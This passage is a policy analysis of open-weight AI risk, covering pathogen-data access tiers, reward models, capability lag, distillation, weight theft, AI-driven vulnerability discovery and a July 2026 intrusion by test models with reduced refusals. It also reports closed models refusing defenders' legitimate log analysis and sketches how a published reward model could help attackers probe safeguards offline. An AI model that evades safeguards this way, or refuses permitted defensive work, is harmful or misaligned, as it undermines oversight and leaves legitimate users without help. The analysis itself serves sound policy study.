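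#### Does it matter if people know what was left out?

If a developer removes a dangerous subject from its training data and publishes the rest, someone with the weights can also use the dataset to find out what the model never learned and try to supply the missing material.

This knowledge was of very little use in the case of Evo 2, since anyone worried about dangerous viruses, or interested in using them, would have guessed what was missing. A list of the exact items a filter removed could help a bad actor much more, because the developer would already have found the dangerous material. Developers can avoid most of this problem by describing a filter in general terms and keeping the removed items private. Maiwald and colleagues published their methods but withheld the models, the filtered and removed data, and the retraining code.

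### The proposal to control pathogen data by level

If a model can regain a missing skill from public data, one response is to stop publishing the most dangerous data. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose five levels, each with stricter access than the one before:

| Level | What the data could teach a model | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
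| 0 | Anything not listed below; this covers the vast majority of biological data | Open |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed, with a record of who uses the data |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species or escape detection | Users prove their identity |
| 3 | How human viruses spread, cause illness and resist immunity or treatment | Users get approval for a particular purpose |
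| 4 | What makes a potential pandemic virus worse than its known natural forms | Screening before any access |

At the top two levels, researchers would run their programs on a secure computer system and take away only results that had passed a check. They could train a model there, but could not export its weights if they had trained it on the most hazardous data. British and American health researchers already use similar systems for patient records, though not for training large AI models.

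The rules would cover only new data and would apply to companies as well as universities. A new American board would write them, with deadlines for decisions and a right of appeal. Other countries with major laboratories would have to adopt similar rules, because a dataset published in one country is available in all the others.

Jassi Pannu, who co-wrote the proposal, told Axios (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026) that legitimate researchers should still get the data. She objected to posting it "where no one can track who downloads it". She also said developers had no expert guidance on which data was risky, so some were guessing.

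NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) would control access to the models instead. The two approaches are partly alternatives. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that there is less reason to worry about publishing a model's weights if the data needed to retrain it is well protected. Restricting access to that data would protect the public while leaving most biological models open.

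#### Can anyone pick out the dangerous data?

The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) says it is doubtful that anyone can identify in advance the data points that would make a model dangerous and remove them without also losing useful predictions. It says the main option is to exclude "large swaths of data".

Maiwald and colleagues' results partly answer the National Academies' objection. In their second-largest model, removing only proteins from viruses that infect humans (0.11% of the dataset) weakened the model on viral proteins nearly two-thirds as much as removing 4.8% of the dataset. When they removed some virus families, the model mostly performed as well as before on the rest. A narrow control could therefore greatly weaken models on the viruses it covers. But it would also weaken them for people who study those viruses to make vaccines, and that part of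 the objection is harder to answer.

Bloomfield and colleagues describe their levels as hypotheses that still need testing. They assume that the riskiest data comes from experiments that measure what a virus does, such as how well it evades antibodies, rather than from its genetic sequence alone. If models learn to predict those properties from sequences, which are plentiful and already public, controlling the experimental data will achieve much less. The authors acknowledge that several models already predict some viral properties from sequences alone.

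#### What would have happened in January 2020?

The blog post *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) applies the proposal to a real emergency. Scientists openly shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January 2020. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how the virus attached to human cells. Moderna and BioNTech used this work to choose vaccine designs before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March.

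Much of that early work would probably have fallen under level 3 or 4. The proposal would lift restrictions during a serious outbreak, but in January 2020 nobody knew how serious COVID-19 would become. A committee would have had to decide within days, with very little information, and even a short delay could have led to deaths. The post's author still admires the proposal but wants an exception that works without a committee.

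One solution would be to lift controls automatically for any newly discovered human virus and let the board reimpose them later. Controls would then not slow the response to an outbreak, but data that had been open for even a week could not be recalled. Controls are easier to justify for experiments on viruses that are not spreading, since a month's delay would seldom matter to patients.

### How ratings steer a model

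A ratings system contains much less information than a training dataset, and its effect on a model is easier to describe. Developers train a reward model so that the difference between the scores it gives two answers predicts which one a rater would choose:

probability of choosing A over B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If both answers score the same, the predicted probability that a rater chooses A is 50%. If A scores two points higher, it is 88%. Whenever a rater's choice differs from the prediction, training adjusts the reward model to give that choice a higher probability.

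The developer then has the chat model write many answers, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the chat model's weights to make high-scoring answers more common. Developers usually add a penalty for changing the chat model too much, because it may otherwise learn to write nonsense that scores well.

This procedure trains a model to give high-scoring answers, whether or not they are safe. If raters preferred answers that refused dangerous requests, the model learns to refuse them. The most common worry about publishing ratings is that someone could reverse those preferences and use the same procedure to make a model comply.

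#### What a misuser would gain

Someone who already has the weights would gain little from reversed ratings, because removing a model's refusals already costs little money. Ratings are also easy to replace, since a developer or a bad actor can ask another AI model to compare answers. Hackers hardly need ratings, because a program can check whether an exploit works.

Someone without weights would gain even less, because ratings cannot turn a weak model into a capable one. A reward model could be an exception. Developers often build one by copying their language model and replacing its last layer, which picks the next token, with one that produces a score, as Meta did for Llama 2. If a company published a reward model built this way from a closed model, it would also give away most of the closed model's weights.

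A published reward model might also help people get round the safeguards on a closed service. They could test answers against it on their own computers and find harmful ones that it scores as safe. The results might not work on the real service, which also has filters and monitoring. But if a company keeps its main model closed so that it can watch for misuse, releasing the reward model would let attackers do some of their testing where the company can't see it.

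The most serious risk comes from ratings by experts. Suppose a company hired virologists to compare a model's answers about dangerous experiments, to teach the model what to refuse. Their choices and corrections could contain practical knowledge that is missing from published papers. If the ratings were released, anyone with an open model could train it on that knowledge. These ratings would be dangerous for the same reason as the pathogen data at the higher levels, and they should stay private whether or not the company publishes its weights.

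These arguments are based on how training works, not on measurements of the harm published ratings cause. Ratings of general conversation have been public for years. In 2022 Anthropic released more than 160,000 comparisons, along with nearly 39,000 records of people trying to get harmful answers from its models. Many developers, including Meta, have since used the comparisons. Such ratings therefore look like a small risk, which a new release would hardly increase.

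### What outsiders find in published data

The discovery of the abuse images in LAION-5B began with a tip from a researcher who had noticed suspicious words in the captions of a public dataset, according to a second Fortune article (2023). David Thiel of Stanford then designed a search for the images using PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool that recognises pictures similar to ones already on file. Neither of them could have done this with a private dataset. Stanford searched only LAION's data, so its study doesn't show that other image models were trained on clean data.

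Published data also lets researchers test safeguards. Some developers have found that filtering dangerous subjects out of a model's training text works well, but OpenAI found it ineffective for gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues point out that developers often do not disclose how much data they removed or how much computing they used for filtering, so outsiders struggle to explain why the results differ. Maiwald and colleagues could run their experiment only because the protein database and a good account of the original training were public.

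Secret training data also makes a model's dangers harder to judge. *The time window before biological AI spreads* argues that private or state-controlled datasets leave outsiders unsure what a biological model may be able to do. A regulator who knows that a model was trained without data on human viruses has reason to expect it to perform poorly on them, and can test whether it does.

Fully open language models also let people study how training data affects a model's behavior. The research group EleutherAI trained its Pythia models on public data in a known order and saved copies at many points during training. In one experiment, it changed masculine pronouns to feminine ones in the last part of the data, repeated that part of the training, and found that gender stereotyping fell. The Allen Institute for AI, which makes OLMo, offers a tool that finds word-for-word matches between the model's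 answers and its training data. Someone who gets a dangerous answer can therefore check whether the model copied it.

Published ratings can expose faults that are hard to see in the finished model. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examined some of Anthropic's public comparisons and found that people tended to prefer answers that agreed with the user's views. A model trained on such choices may learn to flatter people, a fault OpenAI had to correct in GPT-4o two years later. OpenAI had not published the ratings behind GPT-4o, so outsiders could study the flattery only after it appeared in the model's answers.

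A company could get some of these benefits by letting approved auditors inspect its data in private. They could check for known abuse images or confirm that the data contains nothing on certain viruses. They would be less likely to find problems that nobody has thought to look for, such as the captions that one person noticed in LAION-5B. That is a good reason to publish ordinary text and ratings, which give bad actors little help, but private inspection is the better compromise for data from new experiments on dangerous viruses.

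## Does withholding weights keep a capability from bad actors?

A developer that keeps its weights private can't stop others from releasing theirs. If another company releases the weights of an equally capable model a week later, withholding has delayed attackers by only a week. Supporters of open release often argue that restraint is therefore pointless. That depends on how far ahead the developer is and how many others also withhold their weights.

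### One developer or all of them

When one developer withholds a model, attackers are delayed only until another developer publishes one as good. In the summer of 2026, that could take just weeks. Z.ai published GLM-5.2's weights on 16 June, and Moonshot promised to release the weights of Kimi K3, which is better at hacking, by 27 July. If Z.ai had kept GLM-5.2 private, attackers would have waited about six weeks for a better model.

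Withholding GLM-5.3 would have achieved more, because in tests neither of those earlier models could write complete browser exploits. Its weights were released at the end of August, and the next open model likely to have this ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was expected in early November. Assuming K3.1 Pro can write such exploits too, keeping GLM-5.3 private might have delayed bad actors' access to the capability by about ten weeks. The delay might have been longer, since developers learn from each other's published models and Kimi's developer, Moonshot, would have had one fewer to study.

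The objection fails for a company that is well ahead. If Anthropic had published Mythos Preview's weights in April, attackers could have written such exploits almost five months sooner than they did.

Suppose five companies plan to publish equally capable models, one month apart. If only the first holds back, attackers wait a month. If only one of the other four holds back, attackers lose nothing, because they already have the first company's model. But if all five hold back, attackers have none of these models to download. The small effect of one company's decision is therefore at least as good an argument for a common rule as for giving up on withholding weights.

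A common rule would be hard to establish because it would have to bind both Chinese and American companies, and any company that broke it would attract the users its rivals had turned away.

### How far behind are open models?

Most recent estimates of the general capability lag fall between three and eight months. Epoch AI found an average of four months between January and May 2026, compared with three months between January 2023 and October 2025. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the lag at four to eight months in December 2025. In May, CAISI (2026) judged DeepSeek's V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the best American models. Two months later, CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which came out six months before GLM-5.2.

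To measure how far open models lag behind closed ones, researchers first reduce each model's ability to a single number. Epoch does this by combining the results of many tests into an index. For each day, it takes the best open model available and finds the last date on which the leading closed model was no better. For example, the open model Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, scored 153.5, so on those figures K2.6 was at least five months behind.

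Each score has a margin of error, however, and Epoch counts an open model as matching a closed one unless the closed one is significantly better. If Epoch had required the best estimate of the open model's score to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag would have been six months instead of four.

CAISI borrows its method from school examinations. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and works out how able the models are and how hard the tasks are from the pattern of successes and failures:

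chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

CAISI scores models on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

DeepSeek's own results had made V4 Pro look only two months behind. CAISI committed itself to a set of tests instead of picking them by their results, and the gap varied widely between them:

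| Test | V4 Pro (open) | Opus 4.6 (closed) | GPT-5.5 (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Fixing faults in well-known public software | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (private test) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Hacking puzzles | 32% | 46% | 71% |

The mathematics test can't distinguish these models, because they all get nearly everything right. Developers can also train their models to do well on public tests more easily than on tests they have never seen. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by roughly 4 to 6 months on public ones and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Epoch accepts that its own estimate of the lag may be too short for this reason. Its index also leaves out unreleased closed models.

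A small measured gap between open and closed models doesn't mean that open models can do much real work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, while GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming and other long tasks that made Anthropic so much money. Yet the measured gap was smallest around R1's release in January 2025, when open models were close behind closed models that could do far fewer useful or harmful tasks than later ones. For misuse, the date when an open model can first do a harmful task matters more than how far it trails the best closed model.

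That date also depends on the attacker. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a home graphics card match the best models within a year. Someone with a home computer may therefore wait longer than a gang that can rent data-centre chips. An attacker who needs a model to carry out a long attack on its own may also wait longer than one who needs help with a single step, since open models lagged further behind on AISI's simulated network than on its short tasks.

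### The June 2026 suspension

In June 2026 the American government tried to keep a capability from foreigners, and within days a Chinese company published a strong open model. The details make this coincidence weaker evidence that restrictions are futile than people have claimed.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 went on general sale with heavy safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted defenders. Amazon researchers then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

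On Friday 12 June, after the government learned of Amazon's report, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence to give any foreign person access to either model (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The rule covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

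Sources date GLM-5.2 differently because it had two releases. Z.ai offered it to paying subscribers on 13 June and published the weights on 16 June, according to Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* uses the first release, which came one day after the order. The second release, four days after the order, is the relevant one for open weights.

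The suspension ended in stages. On 26 June the government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government had meanwhile asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners.

The episode shows that an American order cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing a model. Z.ai may not have been responding to the order, though, since a model of that size takes more than four days to train.

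GLM-5.2 was also not a replacement for what Anthropic had switched off. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 scored 51 and Fable 5 scored 60 on an index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The gap was wider on a test of producing business documents, where GLM-5.2 was rated 1,266 and Fable 5 1,587. On the usual scale for such ratings, judges would prefer Fable 5's work about 86% of the time.

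Attackers did not need GLM-5.2 either for the behaviour that led to the order. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese series whose earlier versions had open weights. Every model it tried could write the same demonstration, even its own small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is correct, the suspension kept no new ability from anyone who used that technique. However, no open model could match Mythos 5's full hacking ability.

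Anthropic had never planned to publish either model's weights, so the suspension tested restricting a hosted service. It is little evidence of what would have happened if Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, because people could have downloaded them in the three days before the order.

### How a capability spreads without a release

Rivals can reproduce what a company's model can do even if the company keeps the weights private. The cheapest way is distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. This requires accounts on the service but no access to the weights, so any company that sells a closed model to the public is exposed to it.

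People disagree about how much of China's AI progress distillation explains. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, describes the argument that followed Moonshot's announcement of Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said Moonshot had built a platform for "large scale distillation against U.S. models". Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, did not think distillation could explain away K3's performance. Nathan Lambert also thought people overstated its effect, and said changes in how developers train models were making it less important.

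Ball's view deserves some weight because his employer competes with Moonshot and would gain if people dismissed K3 as a copy. He and Kratsios could also both be right, since Moonshot may have distilled American models on a large scale and still have developed most of K3's ability through its own work.

Hacking tests give some indirect evidence. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 was weak at writing exploits. That is plausible, because closed services often block requests for exploits, so a developer copying them would collect few examples. GLM-5.3's result is harder to explain by distillation, because it nearly matched Mythos Preview, which Anthropic never sold to the public. Z.ai could have distilled other models or obtained Mythos Preview's answers from someone with vetted access. It could also have trained the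 skill directly, because a program can check whether an exploit works.

A rival that stole the weights would get all the model's capabilities at once, and the file is small enough to steal. GLM-5.2's weights take up 1.51 terabytes. Copying a closed model of that size would take less than three and a half hours over a connection of one gigabit per second, or about 140 days at a thousandth of that speed. A company can therefore make theft much harder by limiting how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights, although this would not stop an insider who walked out with a disk.

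If a model's weights are stolen, who else gets them depends on the thief. Somebody who posts them online, as happened with Meta's first LLaMA models, gives them to every criminal who wants them. A government that steals a model for its own spies has good reason to keep it secret. In that case, withholding the weights may still keep them from everybody except the hostile state that stole them.

Rivals can also train an equally good model without copying anything, and doing so takes less computation over time. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used about 66 trillion trillion calculations to train GPT-5, released in August 2025. Less than six months later, Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, which scored almost as high on Epoch's index with about 5.8 trillion trillion, roughly an eleventh as many. The GPT-5 figure is speculative, and distillation may account for some of the reduction. But even if the estimates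 are far off, many more developers can soon afford a capability that only a few companies could afford at first.

### Would the proposed measures slow the spread?

The most direct proposal in Washington was to ban American companies from using Chinese models. Amodei objected that such a ban would not stop criminals from using them. A gang that already breaks hacking laws would be unlikely to obey a rule about which model to use, and it could download the weights from a foreign site.

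A ban might still have a small indirect effect by giving Chinese developers less reason to publish weights. They publish partly to win users abroad, and Zixuan Li, Z.ai's director of product, has said that being open was necessary for people to use its models. Under a ban, Chinese developers would have fewer American users to win, but they could still publish to win users in other countries. Uren opposes a ban because American companies would lose cheap models that they can run on their own machines and that have proved useful for security work.

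A ban would also shield American laboratories from competition. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's technology chief, argued in Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) that without that benefit, the laboratories would have little reason to lobby against open models.

Action against distillation targets developers instead of users. Companies with closed models can look for accounts that collect answers in bulk and shut them down. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also threatened Chinese companies with sanctions and the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. These measures could lengthen the lag by making the best closed models harder to copy. If Ball and Lambert are right, the measures would prevent only part of Chinese developers' progress. They also can't stop anyone from distilling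 an open model, because anyone with the weights can run it privately and collect as many answers as they like.

Chip controls affect all training, including training that doesn't copy another model. In Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, Pukar Hamal, who runs the security company SecurityPal AI, says China still lacks the most advanced chips and the data it needs to compete at the frontier. But a final training run can require only a modest amount of computing. Moonshot could have trained Kimi K2.5 in about three weeks on 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, at the speed Maiwald and colleagues assume for that chip. It would have needed many more chips for experiments and for serving customers, so a shortage would still have slowed it down.

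So chip controls are more likely to delay the next generation of models than to stop a company from matching the last one. They slow Chinese companies' open and closed models equally, and don't affect open models from American companies such as Amazon and Reflection AI.

Export controls on model weights have to work before the weights are published. Khawam argues that they can reduce the risk, but only if governments apply them at the right points. An American licence rule could stop an American company from posting a dangerous model, but once the file is online, there is no exporter left to license. The rule also would not apply to a company in Beijing that trained its own model.

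China's government could restrict the Chinese companies that develop most of the strongest open models. American rules can influence these companies only indirectly. Uren cites reports from July that China was considering export limits on new open-weight models, and doubts that its government will remain comfortable with Chinese firms giving everyone powerful hacking tools. Moonshot still published K3's weights later that month, and Z.ai published GLM-5.3's in August.

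## Do defenders gain as much from open weights as attackers?

Restraint and regulation can delay the spread of a capability but seldom stop it, so it matters who benefits more once anyone can download a model that has it. Many supporters of open release think defenders do. Andrew Ng, the AI researcher who founded DeepLearning.AI, wrote in *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (2026) that openness "casts sunlight on technology and ultimately makes it safer". Like the signatories of the July 2026 letter, he also argued that open models help people protect other things, such as computer networks. These two claims need separate evidence, because a model could be very useful to defenders without becoming any safer itself.

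### The comparison with open-source software

The idea that openness makes a model safer comes from open-source software, whose source code (the instructions programmers wrote) anyone can read and change. Someone who finds a mistake can point to the line that causes it and propose a correction. The project's maintainers check the correction and release a new version. Attackers can read the code too, but one correction protects everyone who installs the new version.

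Some of this is true of open models. Outsiders can look for faults the developer missed, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, and they can publish a retrained version.

But nobody can read weights the way a programmer reads code. Kimi K3's weights are 2.8 trillion numbers, and reviewers can't tell from any single number whether the model will help with an attack. In this respect, an open-weight model is more like a program published without its source code. Reviewers mostly have to run it and see what it does, so they can miss faults that their tests don't trigger. Retraining the model to correct one fault can also cause another.

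Models also differ from software such as browsers in who is harmed by a flaw. A browser flaw endangers the person using it, so that person has a good reason to install the fix. When a model helps with crimes, the danger is to other people, and criminals can keep using the old version. Outside inspection therefore does much more to improve the next model than to fix one already released.

### Early access for selected defenders

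Whether open models help people protect computer systems depends partly on how else they could get access to capable models. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software early access to Mythos Preview, so that they could find flaws before attackers had a similar model.

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by 22 May. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical in severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version.

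Outsiders can't check most of these results. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that the public record excludes flaws that partners find and quietly repair in their own software. In June, the security writer Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. Better evidence comes from a separate project in which Anthropic used its models to scan open-source software and published a running tally.

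### How long repairs take

Finding a flaw protects nobody by itself. Someone has to confirm that it is real and write a repair, and then users have to install the new version. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded Anthropic's tally in May, and Anthropic (2026) gives the figures for November:

| Anthropic's scan of open-source software | 22 May | 2 November |
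|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Repairs that Anthropic knew of | 97 | 629 |
| Share repaired | 6% | 12% |
| Reports without a known repair | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Over those 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers repaired about three, so the backlog tripled. Some of the reported flaws may not be real, because Anthropic sent many of the reports without an independent check. Anthropic may also have missed repairs that maintainers did not announce.

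In May, Anthropic said that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. The true figure is probably higher, because that average leaves out flaws that were still unpatched. Maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported.

Patrick Garrity found even slower progress in the security company VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Between early September and early November, he counted nearly 12,000 new findings but only 15 new fixes, which brought the total number of fixes to 217. Cornelißen explains that Garrity counted only findings marked "fixed" in Anthropic's detailed record, while the total of 629 includes every repair that maintainers had released. By either count, Anthropic's models find flaws much faster than people repair them.

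Garrity also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, and took this as a sign that the company had exaggerated the danger. But a successful defence would also produce a low number, since attackers have less chance to use a flaw that defenders find first. The rise in duplicate findings, from two to more than 1,600 in two months, is more worrying, because an attacker with an open model could also find the same flaws. Garrity thinks the longer a finding waits, the more likely somebody else is to find the same flaw.

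Checking the reports takes up much of the time. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) says he had analysed 34 of them, and that 19 of those were not vulnerabilities and six were minor. According to Cornelißen, curl has received so many reports from all sources that it now accepts those of low or medium severity only in public, where attackers can also read them.

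Repairs go faster when an organisation controls its own code or someone else checks the reports first. Anthropic's business customers used Opus 4.7, an ordinary commercial model, to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects, according to *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026). According to Cornelißen's own small scanning service, projects have repaired 80% of the 120 flaws it reported. Volunteer projects therefore lack people to check and repair flaws more than they lack models to find them. Giving everyone a better model could make that shortage worse, unless people also use it to check findings and write repairs.

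Even a finished repair may not reach users. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses projects that have fixed a flaw in their main code but not in the version people run. Nisimi's research suggests that such gaps used to be hard to find and are now easy to find. Users add further delay. Flaws that attackers are already exploiting typically take three months to patch, according to Moody's research reported by Infosecurity Magazine in October.

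Attackers can move much faster. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can now turn public clues about a flaw into a working exploit, so projects gain less from keeping the details secret while they prepare a release. GLM-5.3's quickest Firefox attack took 12 hours, although the researchers had spent heavily on preparation. Each published repair therefore protects people who install it promptly, but it also helps attackers find those who don't.

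### What open access adds

Z.ai presents its models as a benefit to defenders. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that the company's public ledger listed 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects. This is weak evidence for open access, because Z.ai announced the total two weeks before it published GLM-5.3's weights. GLM-5.3 therefore found its share of the flaws while Z.ai still controlled who could use it. Axios reported that Z.ai credited its GLM models in general, not GLM-5.3 alone, and some outside teams that contributed to the ledger may have used earlier open models.

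When noze read the ledger on 18 August, Z.ai had disclosed 53 of those flaws and was withholding the details of the other 2,383. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes a two-week delay. Anthropic estimates that writing a patch for one serious flaw takes about that long, which leaves no time to install it.

Glasswing's partners had a much longer head start of 143 days, from the announcement of Mythos Preview to the release of GLM-5.3's weights. If a repair takes two weeks to write and three months to reach most users, then when the weights were released, most users would have had repairs only for flaws found in about the first five weeks. This rough calculation suggests that even five months is a short head start.

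Open access helps people left off a list of partners, such as a small software company or a hospital's own programmers. Nobody can take the model away from them. When Anthropic switched off Mythos 5 in June, the trusted defenders who relied on it also lost access. But most organisations run software written by others and need their suppliers to repair it, and those suppliers can often use a restricted or commercial model. The organisations then have to install the update, and a better model only partly helps with that.

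Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can benefit defenders too. Its strengths slightly favour them. According to Z.ai's own model card, GLM-5.3 matches the best closed models at triggering known flaws, which helps people check a bug report or a fix. It is well behind at turning flaws into exploits, solving 130 of 869 tasks in six hours compared with 293 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Defenders' advantage will shrink as open models improve.

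### The Hugging Face incident

The best-known case for open models in defence is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. The intruders were models that OpenAI was testing with their refusals deliberately reduced (OpenAI, 2026). Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion, but its staff then had to work through a log of more than 17,000 actions to find out what the models had done and which passwords they had touched.

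Hugging Face says in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it first tried to analyze the attack log with leading closed models through their commercial APIs. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. Forlini (2026), citing a later account, reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers. With AI, it finished in hours an analysis that it says would usually take days, and the analysis sent no stolen passwords outside the company.

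So the closed models' refusals hampered the defenders, and an open model helped them. OpenAI's account supports this, since it says Hugging Face was already reconstructing the attack with open models when OpenAI's staff got in touch. The open model's role was narrower than some reports suggested. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, says Hugging Face also used GLM-5.2 to detect the attack, but the company credits it only with analysing the log. Hugging Face doesn't say what harm a delay of a few days would have done.

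Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that open models let his staff work "without asking anyone's permission". His business depends on open models, but not needing permission is a real advantage in an emergency. Closed providers can reduce that advantage by approving defenders in advance. Anthropic had announced a programme in May that relaxes some safeguards for verified security professionals, and OpenAI gave Hugging Face trusted access after the attack. Approval would not solve the privacy problem, because Hugging Face would still have to send its logs to a provider.

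Hugging Face advises other companies to have a capable model ready on their own computers before an attack, and says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Ng went further and called the incident a clear example of open models increasing safety. That is true for a model like GLM-5.2, which could almost never write a complete exploit in tests. Analysing a log doesn't require the ability to write exploits, so the incident is a good reason to publish models that can help investigators, but a much weaker reason to publish a model that can also write browser exploits.

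### Who gains in computer security

Attackers probably gain more than defenders for months after an open model with a new hacking ability is released. They can start as soon as the weights appear and need only one unrepaired flaw, while defenders have to repair many flaws and wait for users to install the updates. The evidence for this is fairly good because these delays can be measured. The advantage is not overwhelming, though, since GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month by early October without any publicly known serious attack.

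Over several years, defenders may well gain more than attackers, because they can scan software before they sell it and a single repair can protect millions of users. Anthropic expects models like Mythos Preview to make software far more secure eventually. This long-term gain is much less certain than the short-term disadvantage, because it depends on whether AI becomes as good at checking and repairing flaws as it is at finding them. Equipment that nobody updates will remain vulnerable either way. Early access for software makers shortens the dangerous period, so there is a strong argument for giving it to them much more than two weeks before open release.

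### Biological attack and defence

Amodei thinks biology favours attackers more strongly. In the July statement Anthropic published, he worried that sufficiently capable models might let people quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials. He wrote that defending against such a weapon would take years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and distribute COVID-19 vaccines.

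The history of those vaccines partly supports him. Scientists had chosen designs by March 2020, but mass vaccination began only in December, and much of the world waited longer. Trials, manufacturing and distribution took most of that time. A model that designs vaccines faster would speed up a step that was already quick, and an attacker doesn't need to run trials or make billions of doses.

The strongest reply is that an attack isn't quick yet either. In Active Site's laboratory trial, hardly any novices finished the central tasks, with or without a model. That difficulty protects the public while it lasts, but the result is less reassuring about trained biologists.

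Another reply is that society can block an attack when it becomes physical. Someone who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence generally has to get the DNA from a supplier, who can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. These checks work whichever AI model the customer used. They are most useful if nearly every supplier does them, because an attacker can look for one that doesn't. Even then, an attacker can disguise the sequence, make the DNA on a laboratory machine or start with a natural sample.

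Good masks, cleaner indoor air and routine testing of sewage for new viruses can slow an outbreak before anyone has a vaccine, even if nobody catches the attacker. Suppose 100 people are infected and the number doubles every week. After 100 days there would be about two million infections. If these measures slowed the doubling time to four weeks, there would be about 1,200. Slowing the spread early can matter more than getting a vaccine a few weeks sooner, which weakens Amodei's assumption that defence has to take years. But countries would need to buy the equipment and build the testing systems before an attack, and that could also take years.

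These measures give good reason to expect that defenders could limit a biological attack, but not that open weights help defenders more, because governments and DNA suppliers can take all of them without anyone publishing a model. Biology also has far fewer professional defenders than computer security. Vaccine makers, public health agencies and DNA suppliers are easier to identify, so a closed provider can give most of them special access. Open models would still help some researchers, such as those whose legitimate questions a filter blocks or who work in countries where the best services are unavailable.

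An open model that greatly improved people's chances of making a dangerous virus would therefore probably help attackers more than defenders, at least for the years it would take to improve screening and protection. This conclusion is less certain than the one about hacking, because nobody has published a trial showing that an open model has this effect, and there are no real attacks to study. Amodei wants tests before release to settle who gains, but such tests can measure only how much a model helps an attacker. A country's preparations for slowing an outbreak have to be tested separately.

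## Can a model be opened without its dangerous capabilities?

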